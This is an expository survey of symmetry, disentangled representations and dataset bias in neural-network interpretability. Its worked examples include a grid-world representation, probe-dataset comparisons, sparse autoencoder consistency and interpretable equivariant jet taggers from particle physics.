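Even meaningful features are hard to interpret if every activation depends on all of them at once. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) uses symmetry to define what it would mean to keep them separate. The symmetry group must act on the representation as well as on the world, and the map from the world to the representation must be equivariant. The group must also split into subgroups and the representation into matching parts, so that each subgroup changes only its own part.

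Their example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally or vertically and change hue. An object that leaves the grid on one side returns on the opposite side, and the hues also form a circle. Suppose there are four columns, four rows and four hues, each set numbered from 0 to 3. Each number can be stored as a point on a circle, with 0 at (1, 0), 1 at (0, 1), 2 at (−1, 0) and 3 at (0, −1). The table starts with the object in column 3, row 0, with hue 1.

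| Event | Column, row, hue | Horizontal part | Vertical part | Colour part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 0, 1 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Move one step right | 0, 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Change colour by one step | 0, 0, 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Moving right rotates the horizontal part by a quarter-turn and leaves the other two unchanged, even when the object wraps around the edge. Changing the colour does the same to the colour part. Because a fixed matrix performs each change, Higgins and colleagues call this a linear disentangled representation. To learn how such a network stores colour, a researcher can ignore four of the six numbers.

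The definition works only for factors that vary independently. People often describe an object's orientation by its rotation about three axes, but the order of these rotations matters. Turning a book 90 degrees about one axis and then another leaves it in a different orientation from doing the same turns in the opposite order. The group of rotations in space therefore does not split into one subgroup for each axis. A disentangled representation can still separate orientation from colour, but it has to keep orientation in a single part.

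A greater difficulty is that the same group may split into subgroups in several ways. Suppose a network stores two numbers for the object on the grid. The first is the column plus the hue and the second is the hue, and both wrap from 3 back to 0. Changing the colour increases both numbers by one, so the network has not separated colour from position. But changing the colour and moving one step left increases only the second number, while moving right increases only the first. The representation is therefore disentangled with respect to two other subgroups, "move right" and "change colour while moving left".

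Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that such splits are possible but call them unnatural. The mathematics does not determine which split is natural, so a person has to choose it, or an agent has to discover it by acting on the world. The definition also allows any coordinates within a part. The colour part could use hue or amounts of red, green and blue, and the axes for position could point in any direction.

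### Learning the parts from data

A designer can impose the separation directly only if they know how each transformation changes the input. That change is easy to specify when a whole image rotates. But nobody can write a general rule for how the pixels of a photograph change when one object in it turns to show its back. Many researchers have therefore tried to learn the factors from data.

To learn disentangled representations, researchers have mostly used variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from it. The disentangling versions are trained to make the numbers vary independently, in the hope that each will track a different factor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this cannot work for arbitrary data without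 built-in assumptions, even with unlimited examples.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two factors. Suppose an object's size a and position b, each measured from its average, are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow bell curves, and a and b can be recovered from them. The same collection of images could have come from varying a and b or from varying u and v. A method given only the images has no basis for choosing between these processes, yet a representation that separates size from position mixes u with v. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any two or more independent factors with a density, not only for those that follow bell curves.

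They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. Random starting weights and training settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method. They could not identify the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors, and found no evidence that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks.

Real images have structure that the theorem does not account for. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that some models may naturally tend to learn the true factors rather than the alternatives. In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues think this is why the methods partly work, but they add that the results often lose the circular structure of the factors. In the 2018 grid experiment, for example, the autoencoder learned approximately one number each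 for column, row and colour, but it placed the first and last columns far apart, although they are one step from each other.

Symmetry is a built-in assumption, so it offers a way around the theorem. However, the network still needs data that show how the symmetry acts. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that still images are not enough. In one world, an object's colour might change from red to green to blue and back to red, while in another it changes from red to blue to green and back to red. Both worlds can produce the same set of still images, so telling them apart requires images from before and after a colour change.

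Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on such transitions, using a disc that moved on a plane with wraparound edges. They proved that a linear disentangled representation of the disc's position needs four numbers, two for each wraparound axis, although two numbers are enough to specify it. An autoencoder trained on still images used only two of the four numbers available to it. The one trained on transitions learned a matrix for each movement and came close to the intended four-number representation. But the researchers had decided in advance which two numbers each movement could change, so the network did not discover the separation.

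A newer method assumes less about the transformations. *Equivariance by Contrast* (Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge, 2025) trains a network on pairs of observations from before and after a transformation. The transformation is not labelled, but all the pairs in a batch share the same one. The network encodes the pairs and finds the matrix that best maps the "before" encodings to the "after" encodings. It then applies this matrix to the encoding of a new observation and uses the result to pick the correct outcome from a large set of candidates. Training adjusts the encoder to make these choices more accurate.

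Schmidt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the data determine the representation up to a known ambiguity, a property called identifiability. They assume that each observation comes from a list of d hidden numbers, that different lists always give different observations, and that each transformation multiplies the list by a matrix, without noise. There must be more than d pairs for each transformation and enough variety among the examples and the wrong candidates. The trained network must also match the true probabilities exactly. Its encoding is then Lx, where x is the list of hidden numbers and L is some invertible matrix. If R is the true matrix for a transformation, the learned one is LRL⁻¹.

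The method worked well on artificial data generated to fit the assumptions, where a linear transformation of the encodings accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the hidden numbers. Schmidt and colleagues also tested it on small pictures of simple shapes that could rotate and move. Given a picture and a transformation inferred from other pairs, the network ranked the correct result among its top five out of 20,000 candidates 99.9% of the time. But a classifier using the part of the encoding meant to stay fixed identified the shape and size correctly only 74% of the time, compared with almost 100% for an ordinary method that learns invariant features. Its accuracy fell to about 20% when they greatly increased the number of shapes and sizes. The method needed about six to eight times as many pairs as the theorem requires.

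The unknown matrix L limits what a person can read from the result. Each number in the encoding may be a weighted sum of all the hidden numbers, so one activation could still combine horizontal position, vertical position and angle. Linear algebra can undo some of this mixing. For example, if the hidden numbers form three circles that rotate independently, the learned matrices determine the three planes in which the circles lie.

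Schmidt and colleagues' approach requires the researcher to choose the sizes of the part that changes and the part that stays fixed. It can separate the two cleanly only if the changing part is as small as possible. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) proposes a method that learns during training which components a transformation changes.

### The same equation for different features

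Knowing exactly how a feature behaves under a transformation does not tell us what the feature is. In the rotation experiment by Olah and colleagues, the detectors for curves, boundaries, divots and fur all come in 16 rotated copies and satisfy the same equation. A feature's symmetry does rule out some interpretations. For instance, a feature that repeats after a half-turn cannot be an ordinary curve detector. But symmetry cannot distinguish a curve detector from a fur detector if both repeat only after a full turn.

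The same is true of a perfectly disentangled representation. In the grid example, column, row and hue each move around a circle in four steps. Someone given only the six activations and the matrices that change them could find the three parts, but could swap the names "column" and "hue" without violating any equation. To find out which part stores colour, they would have to recolour the object and see which activations changed.

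For less familiar features, researchers usually look at the images that activate them. Gorton sampled images at ten levels of activation, because the images that activate a feature most strongly can give a misleading impression of what it detects.

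## Does a symmetry constraint avoid biased choices of data?

Researchers name a feature by looking at examples, so a different set of examples can lead them to a different name. A symmetry constraint seems to avoid this problem because the designer fixes the constraint before anyone chooses an example. How much it helps depends on the kind of bias in the examples.

### One network, two explanations

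In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much post-hoc explanations depend on the probe dataset. They took a trained network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice with each of three methods, once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets include object labels for each image.

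The simplest method predicts the network's answer from the list of objects in a photograph, giving each object a weight. With ADE20k, the objects with the largest weights for "cornfield" were field, plant, sky and streetlight. With Pascal, they were tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. For ice hockey arenas, ADE20k gave grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while Pascal gave plaything and road.

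A second method, NetDissect, labels individual neurons with the concepts that activate them strongly. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. One was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one dataset usually scored below NetDissect's threshold on the other, which suggests that these neurons usually don't respond to both concepts.

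The last method, TCAV, looks for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to each concept. For 32 concepts, the ADE20k and Pascal directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. For "rock" it was −0.024. Yet the directions detected their concepts reasonably well, with an average score above 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. A direction that works for rocks in one set of photographs may partly detect whatever usually surrounds rocks in that set.

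Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for instance, have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Such a dataset makes the explanation more accurate for familiar images, but it will also share the training data's biases.

Language models have the same problem. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron that seemed related to song titles in one dataset. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most had nothing to do with song titles, and a collection of books suggested a third interpretation. The researchers advise using several datasets.

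### Features learned from data

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not need a list of labelled concepts, but they learn their features from a network's activations on some dataset. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). They checked how many features from the smaller runs also appeared in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE has one direction for detecting each feature and another for adding it back when it reconstructs the activations. A feature counted as a match only if both of its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same feature in the 500-million-token SAE.

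For one type of SAE, 2.2% of the features met this standard after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. For an older type, the figures were 28.4% and 47.3%. The smaller runs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the largest one, so good reconstruction does not mean that another SAE would find the same features. In one pair of moderately similar features, the one from the smallest run responded to medical words, while its closest counterpart in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

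Which data are selected matters, as well as how much. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations as different from one another as possible. They had a language model describe each feature from examples that activated it, then tested whether the description predicted the feature's activation on new text. Diverse selection produced better descriptions in 79% of the comparisons, but generally worse reconstruction.

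Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trained SAEs on two general collections of text, the Pile and Dolma. SAEs trained on different collections agreed less than SAEs trained on the same one, by about 0.1 to 0.2 on measures with a maximum of 1.

But data cannot explain all of the disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) changed only the random starting weights. Different runs of an SAE with 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features.

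Two papers try other ways of choosing an SAE's training data, but neither gives researchers a neutral dataset. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the dependence on outside data without using symmetry, by training each SAE on text that the language model itself generated. For one model, 29% of the features recurred when training began from different weights, compared with 13% for an SAE trained on a collection of instructions. But in a second comparison, SAEs trained on the Pile did slightly better than those trained on self-generated text for all five models. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) instead recommends deliberately narrowing the data, and trains SAEs only on medical text, because an SAE has a limited number of features and broad data leads it to use them on the most common patterns.

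Even after an SAE is trained, researchers must still choose the text to evaluate it on. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automatic interpretability scores to choices like this one. It compares four collections of text, ranging from web pages to source code.

### The argument for fixing a symmetry first

The argument for symmetry constraints is that the designer fixes a hard constraint before choosing any examples, and the constraint then holds for every input. Conclusions about the representation drawn from the constraint therefore do not depend on a probe dataset. This argument is a reconstruction from works that each support part of it and were mostly written for other purposes.

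Bergomi, Frosini and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a topological-geometrical theory of group equivariant non-expansive operators for data analysis*, come closest to making the first step. They study equivariant operations that never move two inputs further apart, and hope to build networks from them. Choosing the symmetries of each layer would put knowledge into the network before training and keep it from relying on "unwanted noisy regularities in the training data". They also expect the chosen transformations to be easy to interpret. *An Algebraic Representation Theorem for Linear GENEOs in Machine Learning* (2026) continues this research and repeats the claim that such operations can produce interpretable models with far fewer parameters.

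Bergomi and colleagues presented this as a goal for future work, and their promise about noisy regularities is too broad. A network whose output is invariant to rotation cannot use the fact that most cows in its training data are upright, but it can still use the fact that most of them stand on grass. The argument is also about training data, not the data that researchers use to explain a network.

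The second step is standard in the field and appears in introductions such as *Equivariant neural networks*. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* explains why testing cannot replace it. The symmetry it discusses relates a model's predictions to a person's and must hold for any input, but there are far too many inputs to test. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images, or about 10³⁰. For the same reason, it is impossible to establish rotation invariance by running a network on every image, while a proof from the architecture covers all of them.

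In practice, building in a symmetry may have only a small advantage over learning it from data. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) compared networks that learned rotation invariance from transformed examples with networks that had eight rotations built in. On unfamiliar images, the networks with built-in rotations had more invariant internal representations, but the difference was small compared with the gap between the trained networks and ones with random weights. The paper concludes only that equivariant architectures "may be a safer choice" when invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

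The last step is valid, but its conclusion is narrow, because the equation f(gx) = g f(x) does not specify what any activation represents. Related methods therefore use data to produce explanations. *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (2025) explains a network by training a simpler equivariant model to imitate it on a particular dataset, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) turns one of its symmetries into a constraint on pairs of objects that a person has ranked.

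### A skewed set of shapes

A symmetry constraint removes some of the bias that comes from the choice of data and leaves the rest. Suppose a unit gives 1.0 for a certain shape when it is upright and 0.2 when it is turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In one probe dataset, 90% of the pictures show the shape upright and the rest are divided equally among the other three orientations. The unit's average response is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. On a balanced dataset, it is (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.40. The unit therefore seems to be a strong detector of the shape on the first dataset and a weak one on the second.

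If we replace this unit with a rotation-invariant one that averages the four responses, the new unit gives 0.40 for the shape in every orientation, so its average is 0.40 on both datasets. More generally, the average response of an invariant unit depends on how many pictures come from each orbit, but not on how the orientations are distributed within an orbit.

Most designers keep the inner layers equivariant, though. The original unit then has three rotated copies, and each of the four units gives 1.0 for the shape in its own preferred orientation and 0.2 otherwise. On the skewed dataset, their average responses are 0.92, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.23. Anyone who looks at only one unit will still be misled. But the designer knows that the units are copies and can average their responses, which gives 0.40 on either dataset.

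A researcher can get the same answer from an ordinary network by adding three rotated copies of every picture to the probe dataset. This takes four times as many runs, but if the only worry is that the dataset has too many upright objects, balancing it is much easier than redesigning the network.

Neither remedy helps with a bias in background colour. Suppose every picture so far had a green background, and the invariant unit outputs 0 for the same shape on grey. Its average response would be 0.36 if 90% of the backgrounds were green and 0.20 if half of them were. If all of them are green, the researcher may conclude that the unit detects the shape and never learn that its response also depends on the colour. Rotating a picture does not change its background colour, so rotation invariance does not prevent this mistake.

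The differences between ADE20k and Pascal are mostly of this second kind. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with an equivariant network, but a rotation constraint could not have corrected the difference in how often dogs appear, because rotating a photograph does not add or remove dogs. Correcting it would require a symmetry that does, and no simple rule for changing the pixels has this effect.

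### What the training data still decide

A rotation-invariant network trained only on shapes with green backgrounds may learn to detect green. The constraint limits which functions the network can learn, but which of those it learns depends on the data.

In their experiments, Bergomi and colleagues began with 500 random image filters, all equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts of the plane. They used 20 or so labelled images from each of two classes, such as fives and sevens, to select the filters that gave similar results for images of the same class. All 500 filters satisfied the symmetry constraint equally well, so the researchers could not have used it to choose among them. Different images might have led to a different selection.

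Naming the selected filters would also require examples. A name found for one unit applies to its rotated copies, so a mistake in naming that unit is repeated in the copies. In the green-background example, a researcher who wrongly called one equivariant unit a shape detector would misname four units instead of one.

### Datasets with a preferred orientation

The skewed set of shapes is not unusual. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) studies datasets in which an object and its rotated copy are not equally common, which it calls distributional symmetry breaking. The correct answer may still be perfectly symmetric. For example, the correct label for a mug is "mug" at any angle, even if nearly all photographs show it standing up.

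To measure the imbalance, they randomly rotate half of the dataset and train a small network to tell whether an example was rotated. If the original orientations were evenly spread, rotation does not change the distribution, so no classifier can do better than 50% on new examples.

The highest possible score depends on the group. Suppose all the original images are upright and the group consists of quarter-turns. The best strategy is to call upright images original and all others rotated. This fails only when the random turn is zero degrees. That happens for a quarter of the rotated half, or 12.5% of all images, so the maximum is 87.5%. For the shapes that were upright 90% of the time, the same strategy is right for 90% of the original half and 75% of the rotated half, which gives 82.5%. With rotations by any angle, the maximum approaches 100%.

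Lawrence and colleagues applied the test to handwritten digits (MNIST), computer models of everyday objects (ModelNet40) and two collections of small molecules (QM7b and QM9). They used quarter-turns for the digits and all three-dimensional rotations for the rest. They also compared ordinary networks with equivariant ones. The first two rows below give the percentage classified correctly, and the last two give prediction errors in thousandths of the unit shown, where lower is better.

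| Task | Score on rotation test | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, tested on rotated data | Trained on rotated copies | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 86.9% | 98.8 | 40.7 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| ModelNet40 objects | 93.9% | 78.1 | 16.9 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| QM7b, dipole vector (atomic units) | 89.7% | 100 | 161 | 52 | 41 |
| QM9, dipole size (debye) | 98.3% | 275 | 471 | 245 | 131 |

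Except in the fourth column, the networks were tested on data in the original orientations. Orientations are far from evenly spread in all four datasets, and the digits almost reach the maximum of 87.5%. Lawrence and colleagues also found strong alignment in other materials data, including a set of crystals written as text for a language model. Changing the order in which the atoms are listed does not change the crystal, but a classifier could tell the original order from a shuffled one 95% of the time.

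Much of this alignment comes from the people and software that prepared the data. The common version of ModelNet40 contains pre-aligned objects, and the program that generated the QM9 molecules aligns them by default. A researcher who knew only the physics would not expect molecules to have a preferred direction, so might never check for one.

On ModelNet40, the ordinary network classified 78.1% of the aligned objects correctly but only 16.9% of the rotated ones. A researcher who tried to explain this network using a probe dataset of aligned objects would not have found this weakness in the data. The equivariant network does not have the weakness, but it was 18 percentage points less accurate on aligned objects because the constraint kept it from using orientation, which had been a useful clue.

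With the molecules, the equivariant networks did better even in the original orientations, so alignment alone does not determine whether a constraint hurts. Lawrence and colleagues used a second test to check whether orientation helps to predict the answer. An untrained equivariant network produces a description of each example's orientation, and another network tries to predict the answer from that description alone. For ModelNet40, the second network classified 12.5% of the objects correctly, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. For the QM9 properties they tested, random rotation increased the error by only 2 to 5%, so the orientations contained little information about the answer. They also made an artificial version of QM7b in which every molecule's dipole pointed along the same axis. Random rotation then roughly tripled the error, and an ordinary network predicted the dipoles better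 than an equivariant one. The second test is useful as a warning, but they have not found a threshold above which a constraint is likely to do harm.

Equivariance may also help with the molecules because their parts are less aligned than the whole. When Lawrence and colleagues cut small neighbourhoods of atoms out of the QM9 molecules, the score on the rotation test fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. An equivariant network can recognise a recurring chemical group whichever way it points. Lawrence and colleagues suggest this as an explanation but have not shown that it is the cause.

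Discarding orientation can make predictions worse even when the correct answer does not depend on it. Lawrence and colleagues proved this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. But if there are more examples than features and no penalty on the weights, using only the invariant features always lowers the expected error. That error is proportional to d / (n − d − 1) for n examples and d features. With 101 examples, this ratio is 50/50 = 1 for 50 features and 10/90 ≈ 0.11 for only the 10 invariant ones.

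When there are more features than examples, the result can reverse. If some non-invariant features closely track the invariant features that determine the answer, they provide a second source of the same information, which helps when examples are scarce. An invariant method cannot use them. Large neural networks resemble this case in some respects, so the theorem makes the loss on ModelNet40 less surprising, although it does not directly apply there.

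### The choice of group

Whether a preferred orientation is a bias or useful information depends on what the network is for, so it can't be determined from the data alone. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so orientation is essential for reading digits. For a robot that picks objects out of a bin, the alignment of ModelNet40 is an accident of the dataset, and relying on it would be a mistake, but a program that sorts a catalogue of aligned models can legitimately use it.

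A designer has to choose which symmetries to impose, and *Equivariant neural networks* begins by assuming certain ones. In the theory of Bergomi and colleagues, the symmetry group depends on the observer. They give the example of images of skin lesions, where the aim is to approximate a physician's judgement. An equivariant network for this task would therefore build in somebody's view of which differences between lesions are irrelevant.

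The chosen symmetry may also be only roughly correct. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (Manolache, Chamon and Niepert, 2025) says that real data often depart from perfect symmetry because of noise, structural variation or measurement bias. For example, if a scanner distorts one side of every image, a scan of a rotated object is not a rotated copy of the original scan. A network can then be exactly equivariant to rotations of the image and still respond differently when the object itself turns.

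A designer who builds a symmetry group into a network can still make a biased choice, but that choice is easier to examine than a selection of images. "Invariant to quarter-turns" fully describes a constraint, and a critic can dispute it without looking at any data. Nobody can describe the biases of 19,733 photographs so briefly. Designers may, however, choose the symmetries they already understand, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares to searching only under a streetlight.

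## Has anyone read a network that was built this way?

Researchers have read parts of several symmetric networks in particle physics, drug design and simple mechanics. In each case, they had built the network themselves. None of them tested whether anyone else could understand the result or use it to predict the network's answers, and no user study of these networks seems to exist.

Some of these networks are also very small, and most receive inputs that experts chose by hand. Either property could make a network easier to read, even without symmetry. To separate these effects from the effect of symmetry, researchers would have to train an unconstrained network of the same size on the same inputs and try to read that too.

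### A formula with 19 numbers

When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, the quarks and gluons that fly out produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. A fast-moving top quark decays into three lighter quarks, and their sprays can overlap in a single jet. Physicists want to distinguish these jets from background jets, which come from a light quark or a gluon. The standard test has two million simulated jets, each stored as a list of up to 200 particles with their energies and momenta.

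PELICAN receives only a table of invariant dot products, one for every pair of particles. In relativity, the dot product is the product of the two energies minus the ordinary dot product of the momenta. For two massless particles, it is zero if they move in the same direction and grows with their energies and the angle between them.

PELICAN has a second symmetry, because the order of the particles in the list has no physical meaning. Reordering the particles reorders the rows and columns of the table, and the layers are equivariant to this. A linear layer that turns one such table into another therefore has only 15 free weights, apart from constants, for any number of particles. For 80 particles, the table has 6,400 entries, and an unrestricted linear layer would need about 41 million weights.

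In *19 Parameters Is All You Need*, Bogatskiy, Hoffman and Offermann (2023) reduced PELICAN to nanoPELICAN, which has two linear layers with one nonlinear step between them. The upper half of the table repeats the lower half, and the diagonal is zero because all particles in the dataset are massless. This makes nine of the 15 weights redundant, leaving six.

The network is then a single formula built from three kinds of quantity: the dot product of two particles, the dot product of one particle with the jet's total momentum, and the jet's squared mass, which is the sum of all the entries in the table. In *Permutation- and Lorentz-Equivariant Networks for Particle Physics*, Bogatskiy, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) match these to quantities physicists already use. The first is an energy correlator, which combines two particles' energies with the angle between them. The second gives a particle's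 energy as measured by an observer moving with the jet.

For every pair of particles, including each particle paired with itself, the network computes a weighted sum of the pair's dot product, each particle's dot product with the whole jet, the jet's squared mass and a constant. Particles paired with themselves get some extra weights. The network replaces any negative result with zero, then adds up the results over all pairs, and separately over the particles paired with themselves. It does all this twice with different weights, then takes a weighted sum of the four totals and adds a constant. If the final number is positive, the network labels the jet as a top quark.

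For example, suppose a jet has three particles whose pairwise dot products are 6, 2 and 1. Each appears twice in the table, so the jet's squared mass is 18. Suppose also that one of the two sets of weights multiplies a pair's dot product by 1 and the squared mass by −0.1, and all its other weights are zero. The three pairs then give 4.2, 0.2 and −0.8, and the last is set to zero. Each pair counts twice, so the total is 8.8. These weights are invented, but they show how the network can zero out pairs that contribute little to the jet's mass.

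Each set has six weights and two constants inside the nonlinear step and two weights outside it. With the final constant, this makes 21 numbers, of which 19 are independent. One number in each set is redundant, because doubling the numbers inside the nonlinear step and halving the two outside leaves the answer unchanged.

The table compares versions of nanoPELICAN with larger networks. LorentzNet, shown here in a very small version, is also Lorentz-equivariant. TopoDNN is a generic fully connected network. The figures for the two largest networks come from *Economical Jet Taggers* (Petitjean, Plehn and colleagues, 2025). The AUC is the probability that a random top jet gets a higher score than a random background jet. The last column gives the number of background jets for each one misclassified as a top jet, when the network is set to accept 30% of real top jets.

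| Network | Trained numbers | Accuracy | AUC | Background jets per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoPELICAN, one set of weights | 11 | 89.5% | 0.950 | 81 |
| nanoPELICAN, two sets | 21 | 91.8% | 0.972 | 243 |
| nanoPELICAN, ten sets | 101 | 92.1% | 0.975 | 327 |
| Small LorentzNet | 120 | 90.7% | 0.966 | 174 |
| TopoDNN | 59,000 | 92.9% | 0.964 | 424 |
| Full PELICAN | 200,000 | 94.3% | 0.987 | 2,250 |
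| Ordinary transformer | 2 million | 93.9% | 0.986 | 1,613 |

The version with two sets beats TopoDNN on AUC but loses on the other two measures. Its AUC lead is smaller than the uncertainty in TopoDNN's score, which is 0.014, and the small networks' scores are averages over only the best five of 25 training runs. It is still remarkable that a network with so few parameters performs nearly as well as one with 59,000. But nanoPELICAN lets through about nine times as many background jets as the full PELICAN, so an explanation of the small network would leave out much of what makes the large one good.

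The symmetries matter because they let a network with only 19 parameters work at all. Any network that small can be written out in full, whatever its symmetries. Ignoring the order of the particles removes most of the weights, while Lorentz symmetry determines the inputs. These inputs are already informative, since a simple cut on the jet's mass gives an AUC of 0.906. Bogatskiy and colleagues did not train an unconstrained network of similar size, or one that ignored the order of the particles but lacked Lorentz symmetry, so it is unclear how much each symmetry contributes.

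The researchers found that the weights were stable across random starting points, which suggests that they reflect something about the data. They expect the weights to encode quantities such as the top quark's mass. This is plausible, because the constants inside the formula are compared with squared masses and so must be squared masses themselves. The paper writes out the network's full formula but does not list the fitted values, and it leaves their physical meaning to future work. No follow-up seems to have appeared.

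### Weights that sort particles

The full PELICAN is too large to write out, but people can read its last step. Bogatskiy, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) trained it to reconstruct the energy and momentum of a W boson in *Explainable Equivariant Neural Networks for Particle Physics*. A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, which then decays into two more quarks. The network receives only the particles in the jet, with no indication of which came from the W boson.

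Any Lorentz-equivariant function that turns a list of energy-momentum vectors into one such vector can be written as a weighted sum of the inputs, with invariant weights. PELICAN computes a weight for each particle and then takes this sum. An obvious solution gives a weight of 1 to every particle that came from the W boson and 0 to the rest.

Training does not force the network to find this solution. For example, if the arrows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the target is (1, 1), the weights 1, 1, 0 give the right answer, but so do 0, 0, 1 and ½, ½, ½. Energy-momentum vectors have four components, so for any jet with more than four particles, different sets of weights can likewise give the same answer.

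On idealised data without detector effects, PELICAN mostly found the obvious solution, with weights clustered tightly around 0 and 1. Almost all the particles with weight 0 came from the bottom quark, and almost all those with weight 1 came from the W boson. However, 30% of the particles from the bottom quark received positive weights. The network had still largely learned where each particle came from, although it was trained only to predict the W boson's total energy and momentum.

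When Bogatskiy and colleagues added a simulated detector, the pattern became less clear. The most energetic particles from the W boson typically received weights between 0.4 and 0.8, while some low-energy particles received larger weights than before. To find out why, the researchers removed the steps of the detector simulation one at a time. Almost all of the change came from the detector's magnetic field, which bends the paths of charged particles.

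The researchers suggest that a bent path gives the network the wrong direction for a particle but the right energy. The network can reduce the error by giving energetic particles less weight and making up the missing energy with less energetic ones. Since the magnetic field bends positive and negative particles in opposite directions, some of their errors cancel. Two further experiments support this explanation. The weights moved back towards 0 and 1 when the researchers trained the network to get only the energy right, and also when they switched off the magnetic field. With the field off, the typical error in direction fell from 0.047 to 0.016 radians.

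This is a much better example of reading a network than nanoPELICAN, because the researchers proposed an explanation for what the weights did and then tested it. It also didn't require a small network, since this one has about 210,000 trained parameters. However, the explanation covers only the weights, not how the network computes them.

Bogatskiy and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of the two symmetries and say that partial Lorentz symmetry would not have been enough. They did not test this with an unconstrained network. A designer could make any network output one weight per particle and use those weights to sum the particles, and the weights might be just as readable. Lorentz symmetry explains why the weighted sum loses nothing, but the form of the output may matter more to a reader than the symmetry of the earlier layers.

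### Separating symmetry from another constraint

Physicists often want jet networks to be infrared and collinear (IRC) safe, meaning that the output does not change if the jet gains a particle with almost no energy or if one particle splits into two moving in the same direction. Without this property, standard calculations in the theory of quarks and gluons give infinite results.

PELICAN's symmetries do not make it IRC-safe. When Bogatskiy and colleagues added a particle with zero energy to the input of untrained PELICAN models, the reconstructed energies and momenta changed by 0.5% to 14%. Training did not seem to reduce this range. They had to modify the architecture to make it IRC-safe.

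*Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction* (Konar, Ngairangbam and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of IRC safety and symmetry in four networks trained to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets. The input gives each particle's share of the jet's momentum and its position on a flat map of directions. The map's coordinates are the angle around the proton beam and rapidity, which depends on the angle to the beam.

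Two of the networks are both IRC-safe and equivariant. One is equivariant under the group E(2), which includes rotations and shifts of the whole map. The other is equivariant only under O(2), which leaves out the shifts, so it can use a particle's distance from the centre of the jet. A third network is IRC-safe but not equivariant under either group, and a fourth is neither IRC-safe nor equivariant under them. All four ignore the order of the particles.

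Konar and colleagues trained each network ten times. The constraints made almost no difference to performance, with average AUCs between 0.8985 and 0.9000. The researchers then examined the 384 numbers that each network computes for a jet just before its final classifier, using principal component analysis to find the directions along which these numbers vary most.

To interpret these directions, they tried to reproduce them from about 1,000 known quantities called energy flow polynomials. The simplest interesting one multiplies the momentum shares of two particles by the distance between them and adds this up over all pairs. If one particle has 60% of the momentum, another has 40%, and the distance between them is 0.2, counting the pair in both orders gives 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.096. Splitting the second particle into two equal ones at the same position doesn't change this total, and the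 same holds for other such splits. More complicated polynomials combine more particles and distances.

The table shows how much of the variation lies in the first three components, and how much of each component a weighted sum of the polynomials can reproduce, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Network | Variation in first three components | Match, component 1 | Match, component 2 | Match, component 3 |
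|---|---|---|---|---|
| E(2) and IRC-safe | 77% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| O(2) and IRC-safe | 77% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| IRC-safe only | 71% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Neither | 71% | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The largest improvement comes from IRC safety, which raises the match for the second component from 0.65 to 0.88. Adding a symmetry to a network that is already IRC-safe changes that match little, but it raises the match for the third component by 0.06 or 0.07. E(2) also raises the match for the first component by about 0.05.

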